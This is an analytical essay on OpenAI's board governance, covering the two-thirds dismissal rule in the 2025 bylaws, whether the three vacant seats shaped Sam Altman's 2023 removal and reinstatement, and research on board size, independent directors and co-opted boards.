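Before OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The new bylaws of OpenAI Group require the votes of two thirds of its non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter item on the Musk trial. The analysis is by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

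The table compares the new rule with an ordinary majority of the whole Group board, assuming that the chief executive is its only employee member and that everyone votes.

| Non-employee directors | Needed under the two-thirds rule | Non-employees who can block | Needed for a simple majority of the whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 of 9 |

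With six, seven or eight non-employee directors, any three of them can block the chief executive's dismissal. With six or seven, the two-thirds rule requires no more votes than an ordinary majority of the full board would, because excluding the chief executive from the vote offsets the higher threshold. With eight, the rule gives the chief executive more protection, since dismissal takes six votes instead of five and the chief executive needs three allies instead of four to block it.

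The Group's board probably now has eight non-employee directors. After the restructuring, it had seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Zico Kolter, and six of those seven were non-employees. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards. If nobody has left, dismissing Altman now takes six of the eight non-employee directors' votes. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, but they count because the test is whether a director is an employee.

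Shopifreaks' arithmetic doesn't fit the rule it describes. It reports that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to stay in his job, out of eight directors of whom seven could vote, which matches a Group board of seven with Kolter as an observer. Under the rule as reported, he would need three. Two would be enough if Altman's own vote counted, since removing him would take five of seven votes, but then the rule would not be about non-employee directors. Two would also be enough if removal required more than two thirds of the six non-employee directors, because that means five.

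Only the wording of the bylaws can settle how the two-thirds rule treats absences and empty seats, and the account of Schizer's analysis does not reproduce it. If the threshold is two thirds of the non-employee directors *present*, a poorly attended meeting could dismiss the chief executive with fewer votes. If it is two thirds of those *in office*, an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep him. That would be a substantial change from the old arrangement, even if both rules required the same number of votes at full attendance. Under a simple majority of those present, three votes can be enough on a board of seven with a quorum of four.

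If the bylaw counts *authorised* seats, vacancies protect the chief executive as well. With two of eight non-employee seats empty, all six remaining non-employee directors would have to agree. The newsletter's wording suggests that the rule counts directors in office, in which case a vacancy can weaken or strengthen that protection. Going from eight non-employee directors to seven lowers the requirement from six votes to five. Going from six to five leaves it at four, so two directors, rather than three, could block the vote.

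Shopifreaks adds that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still used supermajority rules in 2024, according to the shareholder adviser ISS, and that governance organisations mostly see these rules as a way to entrench management. The comparison is probably loose, because such figures usually describe shareholder votes, for example on bylaw changes, rather than directors' votes on whether to keep the chief executive.

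### Replacing the directors instead

A majority that can't reach two thirds can instead change who sits on the Group's board. The Foundation's board holds that power under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025) and Delaware (Delaware News, 2025).

Neither the memorandum nor the Delaware announcement specifies how many Foundation directors must agree. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation's removal power simply as a board vote. If an ordinary majority is enough, as it is by default in Delaware, the result depends heavily on how many people sit only on the Foundation's board.

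Suppose that, after the restructuring, three of the Group's six non-employee directors had wanted to dismiss Altman and three had not. With Altman voting against it, the motion would have failed at the Group by one vote. If everyone had then voted the same way on the Foundation's board, Kolter, who had no vote at the Group, could have joined the three who wanted a change. That would have produced a tie of four votes to four, and nobody would have been replaced. If Altman had not attended, four votes of seven would have been enough, so whether he kept his job would have depended on whether he was at the meeting.

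The Foundation's voting position improved in September 2026, when Paul Christiano became a Foundation director but only an observer at the Group. Assuming again that nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, so six votes make a majority: the eight non-employees who also sit on the Group's board, Altman, Kolter and Christiano. If the eight were evenly split, the motion to dismiss Altman would get four votes at the Group, two short of the six it needs. But if Kolter and Christiano sided with the four in favor, they would have a majority at the Foundation and could replace some of the Group's directors and try again.

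That route is slower and much more visible than a single vote, and both Foundation-only directors would have to support it. Still, it makes three friendly directors a weaker defence than they appear to be under the two-thirds rule, as long as the Foundation can act by simple majority.

The agreement with California leaves some room to change how many votes it takes to dismiss the chief executive. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines, or to make a bylaw change that disproportionately harms the Foundation's special class of shares. The Foundation must also give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as one that would take away its sole right to appoint directors. The number of votes needed for dismissal isn't on that list, so depending on how the Group's bylaws can be amended, its directors might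 be able to raise or lower it themselves.

Shareholders can remove Group directors too, though this is hard against the Foundation's wishes. Not For Private Gain, citing the Group's certificate of incorporation, reports that removal takes two thirds of the shareholder vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed a removal, about 90% of all other shares would have to vote for it.

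Investors who managed this could use it to save a chief executive from dismissal. On a Group board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year. Suppose six of the eight non-employee directors, the minimum needed, wanted to dismiss him, and the investors removed three of those six. The remaining three votes out of five would fall short of two thirds, and the dismissal would fail until the Foundation filled the empty seats.

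## Did the three empty seats help or hurt the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive?

Four directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, but he returned within a week. They told the public little except that he had not been candid. Over the weekend, the company told employees that the cause was a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, not malpractice over money, safety or security (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). The directors had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. On Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

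Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. By Monday hundreds of staff had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men, and more than 700 of about 770 soon had. Ilya Sutskever, who had read Altman the board's decision, also signed.

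OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday. MacLellan, in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023), counted four days from dismissal to reinstatement. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) gives five days, probably because it was already Wednesday on the East Coast when the news came out. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

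The three seats that had emptied earlier that year may have given Altman's critics a majority they would otherwise have lacked. But the vacancies may also have left the board too small and inexperienced to enforce its decision. Or they may not have mattered, if staff and investors could have reversed the decision of a board of any size.

### Would a full board have voted the same way?

The best-known version of the argument about votes is in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #12*. He writes that five of the nine directors were loyal to Altman, even without counting Sutskever. Altman then let three of these allies leave and did not replace them, although he knew plenty of well-qualified people who would have supported him. Mowshowitz regards this as astonishing incompetence.

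He doesn't name the five. But Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all voted for the dismissal, so if Sutskever isn't one of the five, they can only be Altman, Brockman and the three members who had left: Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd. The claim is therefore true only if all three would have opposed the dismissal. If one of them had joined the four who voted for it, it would have passed by five votes to four.

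The table shows what the four would have needed if some of the departed directors had stayed on the board. It assumes that everyone attended and that the other six voted as they did or presumably would have.

| Departed directors still serving | Directors in office | Votes needed | Extra votes the four would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | None |
| One | 7 | 4 | None |
| Two | 8 | 5 | One of the two |
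| All three | 9 | 5 | One of the three |

Hurd's departure in July, the last of the three, did not affect whether the four directors could dismiss Altman. The dismissal would still have passed by four votes to three if Hurd had rejoined the board when his campaign ended in October and voted for Altman, or if the directors had given one seat to Bret Taylor, whom Altman had proposed, and he had voted the same way. Altman needed two more reliable votes to force a tie, which would have kept him in his job.

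On a board of nine, the four would have needed one more vote from the three departed directors. If each of the three had a one-in-five chance of supporting the dismissal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With a one-in-ten chance each, it is about 27%. But the three would have heard the same evidence and talked to each other, so they would probably have voted alike more often than this assumes, which lowers the chance of getting that vote.

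What each of them would have done is a guess, though some guesses are better than others.

Zilis has given the most evidence about her own views. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she testified that she considered Altman a friend but that several incidents had made her doubt his candour. In one, reported by Local News Matters (2026), OpenAI was considering a large energy contract with Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale, and in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men disclosed their interest and did not vote, but Zilis thought the deal was out of line with everything else the board had considered, and it gave her a bad feeling.

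After the dismissal, however, she texted Altman that she had no idea what was going on and that she cared about him as a person, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She hadn't seen the board's evidence, so a kind note to a friend is weak evidence of how she would have voted after seeing it. Her testimony also needs discounting because she has ties to Musk and was his side's witness. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her earlier deposition.

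Hurd had shown some sympathy for the critics' general outlook. As a candidate, he published a plan in September 2023 for strict rules on civilian AI and a new part of the federal government to deal with it. But the directors did not dismiss Altman over AI policy, and Altman had been willing to help pay for Hurd's campaign. In the staff letter, employees who wanted Altman back also suggested Hurd, along with Taylor, as the kind of new independent director they would accept, so they evidently did not expect him to side with Toner.

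Hoffman may have had a grievance, if Altman did force him out. But he also sat on the board of Microsoft, and the four directors did not tell Microsoft's executives of their plan until the last moment. Hoffman would have had to keep the plan secret from Microsoft or stay out of the vote. If he had stayed out, the four would still have needed a fifth vote.

Sutskever's testimony is better evidence than any of these guesses. Bloomberg Government reported from the trial that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, since late 2022. In his 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He knew all nine directors, and he evidently judged that the full board would not have acted. He may have misjudged Zilis, since he probably would not have sounded out directors he thought were friendly to Altman.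 But his testimony strongly supports the view that the departures made the attempt possible, because he was one of its main organisers and says he was waiting for that kind of change.

Filling the three seats might also have changed the events that led to the vote. Altman's attempt to push Toner out made sense on a board of six, where her exit would have given the three executives a majority. On a board of nine, it would have left five non-employees and three executives, so he might not have tried. If he hadn't, the directors would have lacked one of their main reasons for distrusting him. No document can show whether their other reasons would have been enough for them to remove him.

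### Too few directors, or too little preparation?

During the crisis, MacLellan asked governance specialists what had gone wrong. Several thought the board was not up to the job. Laurie Yoler, an investor who had served on more than 25 Silicon Valley boards, said that companies always do better with a larger board and a mix of experience. She said directors in any industry need to know how to handle big partners, employees and conflicts of interest. MacLellan pointed out that OpenAI's board had once included Musk and Hoffman but had no comparable figures when it dismissed Altman.

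These comments came three days after the dismissal, when nobody outside knew the directors' reasons, and "always" is a strong word for a lesson from one person's career. It is more useful to ask which of the board's mistakes a few more directors might have prevented.

Some of the board's problems had nothing to do with its size. Evan Epstein, who teaches law in San Francisco, was amazed that the chair did not know about the meeting. The four directors who removed Altman left out the chair, Brockman, because he was Altman's closest ally and would have warned him. A board of nine that wanted to surprise Altman would have had the same problem, and more people who might have told him.

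The directors' poor explanation for dismissing Altman did more damage than the empty seats. Mowshowitz, drawing on the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, writes that much of their evidence came from Murati and that they kept quiet largely to protect her. They did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman, although they were asking her to replace him and relying on her support. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she testified to pressing the directors for a fuller justification. She had her own serious complaints about Altman, but she told the court that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent.

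An experienced director might well have insisted on telling Murati the reasons and finding out whether she would stand by the decision. Hoffman had that kind of experience, so his departure was a loss in this respect. But D'Angelo had run Quora for years, and his experience did not prevent the mistake. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience in board matters, which three more directors with backgrounds like Toner's or McCauley's wouldn't have fixed.

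Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, thought the directors might have made the right decision and then undermined it by carrying it out poorly. She told MacLellan that announcing it on a Friday afternoon looked fishy and gave employees no time to absorb the news.

OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving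 Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

This is good evidence that the process was poor, and it fits what Murati said, but it is weaker evidence on whether Altman deserved to go. Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, who joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman had made his return conditional on a new board that "would work with me". OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis told the court that the most troubling part of the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

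Mowshowitz disagrees with the review, arguing that if Hagey's reporting is accurate, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman, above all because he misrepresented one director's views to another. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and WilmerHale accepted that the directors were entitled to do what they did.

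The specialists found the replacement board no more reassuring. It had three members, D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers, half as many as the board they had just called small. Patricia Lenkov, who recruits executives and directors, told MacLellan that it was too small to produce the opposing arguments that protect a board from groupthink. She also wanted a proper succession plan with more than one backup, because the weekend had shown how much OpenAI depended on one person. But she also advised the directors to present a united front and declare their unequivocal support for Altman, which seems hard for three people to do while also supplying opposing arguments.

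Employees cared about whether Altman was in charge, not how many directors the board had. Hundreds of them had demanded that the old directors resign, yet they immediately accepted a three-person board, half the size of the old one, and went back to work. If the number of directors had made the dismissal illegitimate in their eyes, the new board should have bothered them more.

### What staff and investors could undo

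Microsoft's offer to hire the hundreds of employees who threatened to resign made their threat believable, because they could leave without losing a salary. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at the $86 billion valuation. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

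Mowshowitz thinks the decisive imbalance was that Altman was willing to let OpenAI collapse and the directors were not. Toner and McCauley reached a related conclusion in a 2024 Economist article, quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). They wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one about their own mistakes, but the speed of the reversal supports it, as does the fact that the formal rules gave Microsoft and the staff no vote.

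The staff and investors still needed the directors' agreement to bring Altman back. Once he and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained. If the 2016 voting rule still applied, three of them had to agree to his return. None of the four had opposed the dismissal, so three had to change their minds or give way. Sutskever did, which left the staff and investors needing two of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

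A narrow vote by a full board to dismiss Altman would have been easier to reverse. Suppose all nine directors had been serving and one of the departed three had joined the four who voted to dismiss him. After removing Altman and Brockman, the board would have had seven members, two of whom had voted to keep Altman. Reinstating him would have taken four votes, so only two of the five who had dismissed him would have needed to change their minds. The four could have avoided this only by also persuading the other two or removing them from the board. If all seven had voted for dismissal, four would have had to change their minds.

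The empty seats helped the four directors win the vote and left Altman with no allies on the board once he and Brockman were gone. He came back anyway when three of the four had to concede, which supports the view that outside pressure decided the matter.

Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Altman, pressed on the board's complaint about his candour, said he doubted it was the full reason for his removal. He also said the directors had asked him to come back the morning after his removal, a Saturday, before the staff letter and Microsoft's offer. If he is right, at least some directors were wavering before the threats became concrete, which would make their lack of preparation more important and the letter less so. He did not say which directors asked, and he has an interest in remembering the board as regretting its decision.

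McCauley recalled that a campaign was already under way. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an evil coup.

No one can check whether a better-run dismissal would have survived. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. The directors had material that might have changed some minds, including a memo in which Sutskever described Altman as showing a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the staff might have signed the letter even if they had read this material on the first afternoon, because the share sale depended on investors still wanting to buy into the company.

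### What a full board did not know

The trial added sworn testimony about a problem that began before any of the three directors left. Musk's lawyers played recordings of Toner's and McCauley's depositions to the jury on 6 and 7 May 2026, and neither appeared in person.

Toner said that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products. She found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being informed. She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a slightly different but compatible account from Business Insider, in which Toner first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

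All nine directors were in office when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, the last to join, had arrived in autumn 2021, and Hoffman, the first to leave, left in January 2023 at the earliest. Three of the nine were executives, who presumably knew about the launch. The other six, who were not employees, were left uninformed. A year later, the board had only three non-employee directors.

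Zilis supported Toner on this, telling the court that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about such a release happening without any communication with directors. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally.

The clearest evidence that filling the three seats would not have fixed the board's supervision comes from late 2022, when every seat was filled, as far as anyone can tell, and non-employees outnumbered executives two to one. The board still learned of the company's most important product after the public did. By Zilis's account, the directors then complained, and there is no sign that they did anything more forceful. Toner has said that the directors took years to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. He had more non-employees to convince when the board was full, but he apparently convinced them.

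OpenAI's managers could fairly say that they saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview, that few people expected it to become famous, and that boards don't normally approve every product. That defence is weaker for later incidents. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of its main model, in November 2023 without a review by the safety panel it ran with Microsoft, and that Altman told the board no review was needed. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman had told Murati that the legal department had cleared skipping the review, but the company's top lawyer denied it. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was defensible but misreporting the lawyer was not.

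By then the board had shrunk from nine members to six, and directors had lacked reliable information at both sizes. The six-member board tried to remove the chief executive, perhaps because it was smaller or because it had more grievances by then. Board size and grievances changed together, so their effects are hard to separate.

McCauley described several concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and alarm among senior managers. She said the directors seriously doubted whether they could trust what the chief executive told them. She also described a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

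Altman rejected most of this when he testified on 12 May. He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him saying that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and reports that he denied fostering a toxic culture of lying. He and the directors agree that the board no longer believed him, but disagree over whether he meant to mislead it.

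On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that she had been ready to dismiss the claims immediately. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary.

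Even a verdict on that question would not have settled whether Altman had deceived his directors, which was only part of Musk's case. Musk's lawyers asked for a separate final judgment so that they could appeal, but they had not done so when the commentary appeared, some time after 10 August. Musk's remaining claims are mostly about competition between AI companies, and none requires a court to decide what Altman told his board. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, to mediate those claims.

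## What does research find about board size, independence and lost directors?

Economists who compare many companies' boards have trouble isolating the effects of board composition, because companies choose their own boards and a company in trouble may add or lose directors as a result. The same problem arises in judging OpenAI's board in 2023, when the number of directors and their trust in Altman fell together. The most useful studies therefore look at boards that changed for outside reasons, such as a legal requirement or a director's death.

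### Do companies do better with smaller boards?

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that investors valued those with fewer directors more highly. He measured value with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The pattern held after he allowed for size, industry, growth opportunities and insider share ownership. He also found that chief executives with small boards faced a stronger threat of dismissal, which is a more direct measure of supervision than share value.

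Comparing companies' board sizes with their performance can't settle whether large boards cause poor results, because shareholders and managers choose how many directors to have. A company in distress may add directors, in which case the poor results caused the large board. Researchers have repeated the comparison in many countries and mostly found that larger boards went with worse performance. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger board size and decreasing firm value in small firms*, found this among small and midsize Finnish companies, whose boards were probably closer in size to those of AI developers. But a study of the Netherlands and one of South Korea found no clear relationship, and studies of Australian companies and American banks found that larger boards went with better performance.

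Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, argued that the relationship between board size and company value depends on how complex the company is. Value fell as boards grew among simple companies but rose among complex ones, which need more advice from their directors and have larger boards with more outsiders. The number of outside directors accounted for the relationship among complex companies. Mixing the two groups produced a U-shape across all the companies, with value highest at those with very small or very large boards.

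Coles and colleagues also found some evidence that research-intensive companies have a larger share of insiders on their boards and are worth more when they do. Insiders know the company's technology, which matters more in such businesses. An AI developer is complex and does a lot of research, so these results favour a fairly large board that includes several executives. They are weaker evidence on whether such a board would supervise the chief executive well. Executives who understand the technology can advise a board but still be reluctant to vote against their boss, although Sutskever voted against his.

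A German law allows a better test of size. Large German companies have a management board of executives, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees those executives. Since 1976, the supervisory board has needed at least 12 members if the company has between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 if it has just over 10,000. A company with 10,100 employees should resemble one with 9,900 in most other ways, so if results drop sharply at that line, the extra seats are the likely cause.

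*Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compares companies on either side of the law's threshold over three decades. It also compares large and smaller companies before and after the law took effect. Both comparisons gave results in the same direction.

| | Companies near the line, 1987–2016 | Companies before and after the 1976 law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the test | 67, or 104 in a wider band | 38 above the line and 38 below |
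| Fall in return on assets | 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points | 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points |
| Fall in Tobin's Q | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

These are big effects, since the average company in the later sample earned a return on assets of about 7%. Jenter and colleagues also repeated the first test at eight headcounts where the law requires no change, and found no significant fall at any of them. The fall was larger when they left out companies that had crossed the legal threshold in the previous three years, so the poor results did not come from the upheaval of adding people.

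The samples are small, though, and managers partly control how many people they employ. A company that wanted to avoid a bigger board could have stopped hiring at 9,900. Jenter and colleagues found no bunching of companies just below the threshold, but they accept that they can't rule out such avoidance. The 1976 test is less exposed to this problem because companies had little time to cut staff after the government published the threshold.

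Profit margins were about three points lower at companies above the threshold, where boards were larger. This may mean weaker control of costs. Share prices also reacted worse when these companies announced acquisitions. But Jenter and colleagues found no sign that larger boards paid executives more or replaced chief executives less often.

The last result is in tension with Yermack's finding about the threat of dismissal but doesn't refute it. Although the German study best isolates the effect of board size, its evidence is weakest on supervision of the chief executive. Those data cover 306 company-years, and the chief executive changed in about 9% of them, or roughly 28 times, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

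It also compares boards of 12 with boards of 16, and American boards are usually smaller than either. Jenter and colleagues cite research putting the average at public companies at 9, down from 11 in the 1950s, so OpenAI's board was an ordinary size in January 2023 and a small one by November. Evidence that 16 directors are too many wouldn't show that nine are. German supervisory boards of this kind also give half their seats to employee representatives, and the chair usually has a second vote to break ties, which prevents the kind of deadlock that OpenAI had.

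Directors who joined after a company crossed the legal threshold for a larger board were more likely than existing directors to sit on at least three boards, and less likely to have executive experience. Jenter and colleagues suggest that companies legally required to expand their boards could not wait for the right person. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only a plausible guess.

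### What happens when a director dies suddenly?

Comparing companies before and after a director resigns is a misleading way to measure the effect of an empty seat, because directors may leave when they expect trouble. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) argued in *The dark side of outside directors* that outside directors who expect bad news have reason to leave, both to protect their reputations and to avoid the extra work. They found that after surprise departures, companies performed worse and were more likely to have to correct their published accounts. The directors may have left because they expected these problems, so the findings don't show that losing them caused the damage.

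*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) examines how share prices moved when American directors died suddenly between 1994 and 2007, since the timing of a sudden death does not depend on a company's expected profits. The sample had 229 sudden deaths, including those of 108 independent directors, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). The share price fell by an average of 0.85% when an independent director died, or about $35 million at a company of average size.

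The method depends on the deaths being unexpected. Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008, preliminary draft) searched newspapers and company filings for directors who had died, found 698, and kept the 270 whose deaths were sudden. They excluded deaths from cancer, suicide and complications after surgery, as well as any death for which newspapers gave conflicting accounts. They then estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market and treated the rest of the movement around the date of death as the reaction to the death.

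The draft also compares independent directors with others. Over four trading days, shares fell by 0.87% after the death of an independent director and by 0.53% after the death of an insider. Investors showed no statistically significant reaction to the deaths of insiders, or of "gray" directors such as former employees and the chief executive's relatives. The figures changed before publication, but a gap of a third of a percentage point is weak evidence that investors value independence itself.

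According to HKUST's summary, share prices fell more after an independent director's death when the board had few outsiders, and when the director had chaired the board or sat on its audit committee. They fell less for long-serving directors. For directors appointed by the current chief executive, the price change was 1.8 percentage points more favourable, enough on average to offset the fall.

Investors also reacted more strongly to the loss of a swing vote, meaning the director whose seat gave independent directors their majority. Will Hurd held roughly that position at OpenAI. He left to run for president rather than over the company's performance, so his departure is closer to a sudden death than most resignations are. OpenAI had no listed shares, however, so there was no share-price reaction to compare.

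*Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a much larger figure from the same study, an average fall of about 5%. That number comes from 30 directors who sat on several boards, as outsiders on some and insiders on others. Comparing how share prices at different companies react to the same person's death is a way to rule out the possibility that independent directors are simply abler people. But share prices in this small group fell by 3.52% even before Nguyen and Nielsen made that adjustment. Most of the difference between 0.85% and 5% therefore comes from who is in the group, and people who die while holding several directorships are not typical.

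### Is it the seat or the person?

When a director dies, the share price reacts to the loss of that person, to the successor investors expect, and to any worry about the months in between. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much is due to losing the person and how much to the vacancy. If investors expected an equally good successor, the fall would measure only the cost of the gap, but the price would fall even if the company filled the seat the next morning if they thought nobody could match the dead director.

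Other research on sudden deaths suggests that the effect of losing a director depends a good deal on who the director was. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2014) ranked independent directors by how central they were in business networks. Company value fell significantly when well-connected directors died, but not when the others did. If an empty seat by itself lowered a company's value, value should have fallen in both groups.

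*Zombie Board* found that companies do best when their directors have served for a moderate time, long enough to learn the business but not so long that they become entrenched. When an outside director died suddenly, the share price rose if the death moved the board's average tenure towards that level and fell if it moved the average away. Investors apparently thought that some boards were better off without the director who died.

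A director's death can also affect the people who remain in ways that a resignation would not. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported on a Rice University study of 296 independent directors who died between 2002 and 2012. Chief executives made fewer acquisitions after the deaths, perhaps because they were reminded of their own mortality. This happened even when the director had served with the chief executive on another company's board and no seat had opened at the chief executive's own company, so a vacancy there can't explain the change.

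### The colleagues who take over the work

When a director dies, the others on the same committee have to take on that person's work. *Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) measured the effect of this extra work at other companies where those directors also held board seats and no director had died.

Suppose a director of company A dies, and a surviving colleague at A also sits on the board of company B. If the two served on the same committee at A, the survivor has more to do there and less time for B. If they shared only the board, the survivor's committee work doesn't grow in the same way. Company B has a full board in both cases and never employed the person who died, so the dead director's talents can't affect the comparison.

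Falato and colleagues collected 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007 and identified 2,551 other companies where a surviving colleague of the deceased was also a director. After sudden deaths, shares fell by 1.55% at companies whose director had shared a committee with the deceased, and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.19% at the others. The difference was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which probably has the heaviest workload, and when the surviving director was already busy. Over time, the affected companies' earnings reports became less reliable and their chief executives received more favorable pay. A smaller test using the deaths of 189 chief executives gave similar results.

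This is good evidence that it matters when a vacancy leaves committee work to fewer people. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because it implies that a company suffers more when one of its directors gets busier elsewhere (1.55%) than when an independent director dies (0.85%). The two studies used different companies and periods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it is still odd that the first is larger. It seems reasonable to conclude that overwork does some harm and that nobody knows how much.

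Some directors hold a seat but have no time for it. *How valuable are independent directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) estimates that outside events seriously distract about 20% of independent directors in a typical year. It reports that these directors attend fewer meetings and resign more often, and that companies with more of them lose value, make worse acquisitions and keep less reliable accounts, especially when the distracted directors have important supervisory roles. Several directors of AI developers also run other large companies, including Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. The study examined sudden shocks rather than the ordinary demands of another job, but a crisis at the other company would be such a shock.

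### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Whether filling a seat helps depends partly on who fills it. Chief executives usually influence the choice of new directors, even when a committee of independent directors formally makes it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, built a simple measure of that influence. They called a director co-opted if the director had joined after the current chief executive took office, and then calculated:

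co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ number of directors on the board

Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large and midsize American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% had joined the board under the current chief executive. Only about a third of directors were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office.

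They then asked whether co-opted boards reacted differently to poor results. A company rarely admits in public that it has dismissed its chief executive, so they counted any chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced. This rough rule also counts people who left for a better job. Departures before 60 happened in 2.5% of company-years.

Boards are normally more likely to replace a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues estimated the strength of this link at 1.33 on a board with average co-option and 0.48 on a board one standard deviation above average, where roughly four fifths of the directors were co-opted. On a fully co-opted board it was 0.09, so a bad year for shareholders made almost no difference to the chief executive's chances of keeping the job.

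This result is about what prompts a departure, and it doesn't mean that chief executives with co-opted boards seldom leave. In the same regressions, forced departures were more common when co-option was high and the shares had only kept pace with the market. This may be partly because co-option builds up while a chief executive is in office and drops when a new one arrives, so it tends to be high in the year of any departure.

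A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was also associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, but pay was not more closely linked to results. Capital investment was 3% higher, which fits the idea that chief executives with more co-opted boards had more freedom to expand.

The share of independent directors, the usual measure of board independence, predicted much less. Once Coles and colleagues controlled for co-option, that share had no significant effect on whether chief executives lost their jobs after poor results, and a higher share was not associated with lower pay. Co-opted independent directors looked about as lenient as other co-opted directors. Among independent directors, it was those who joined the board before the chief executive took office who were associated with stricter supervision.

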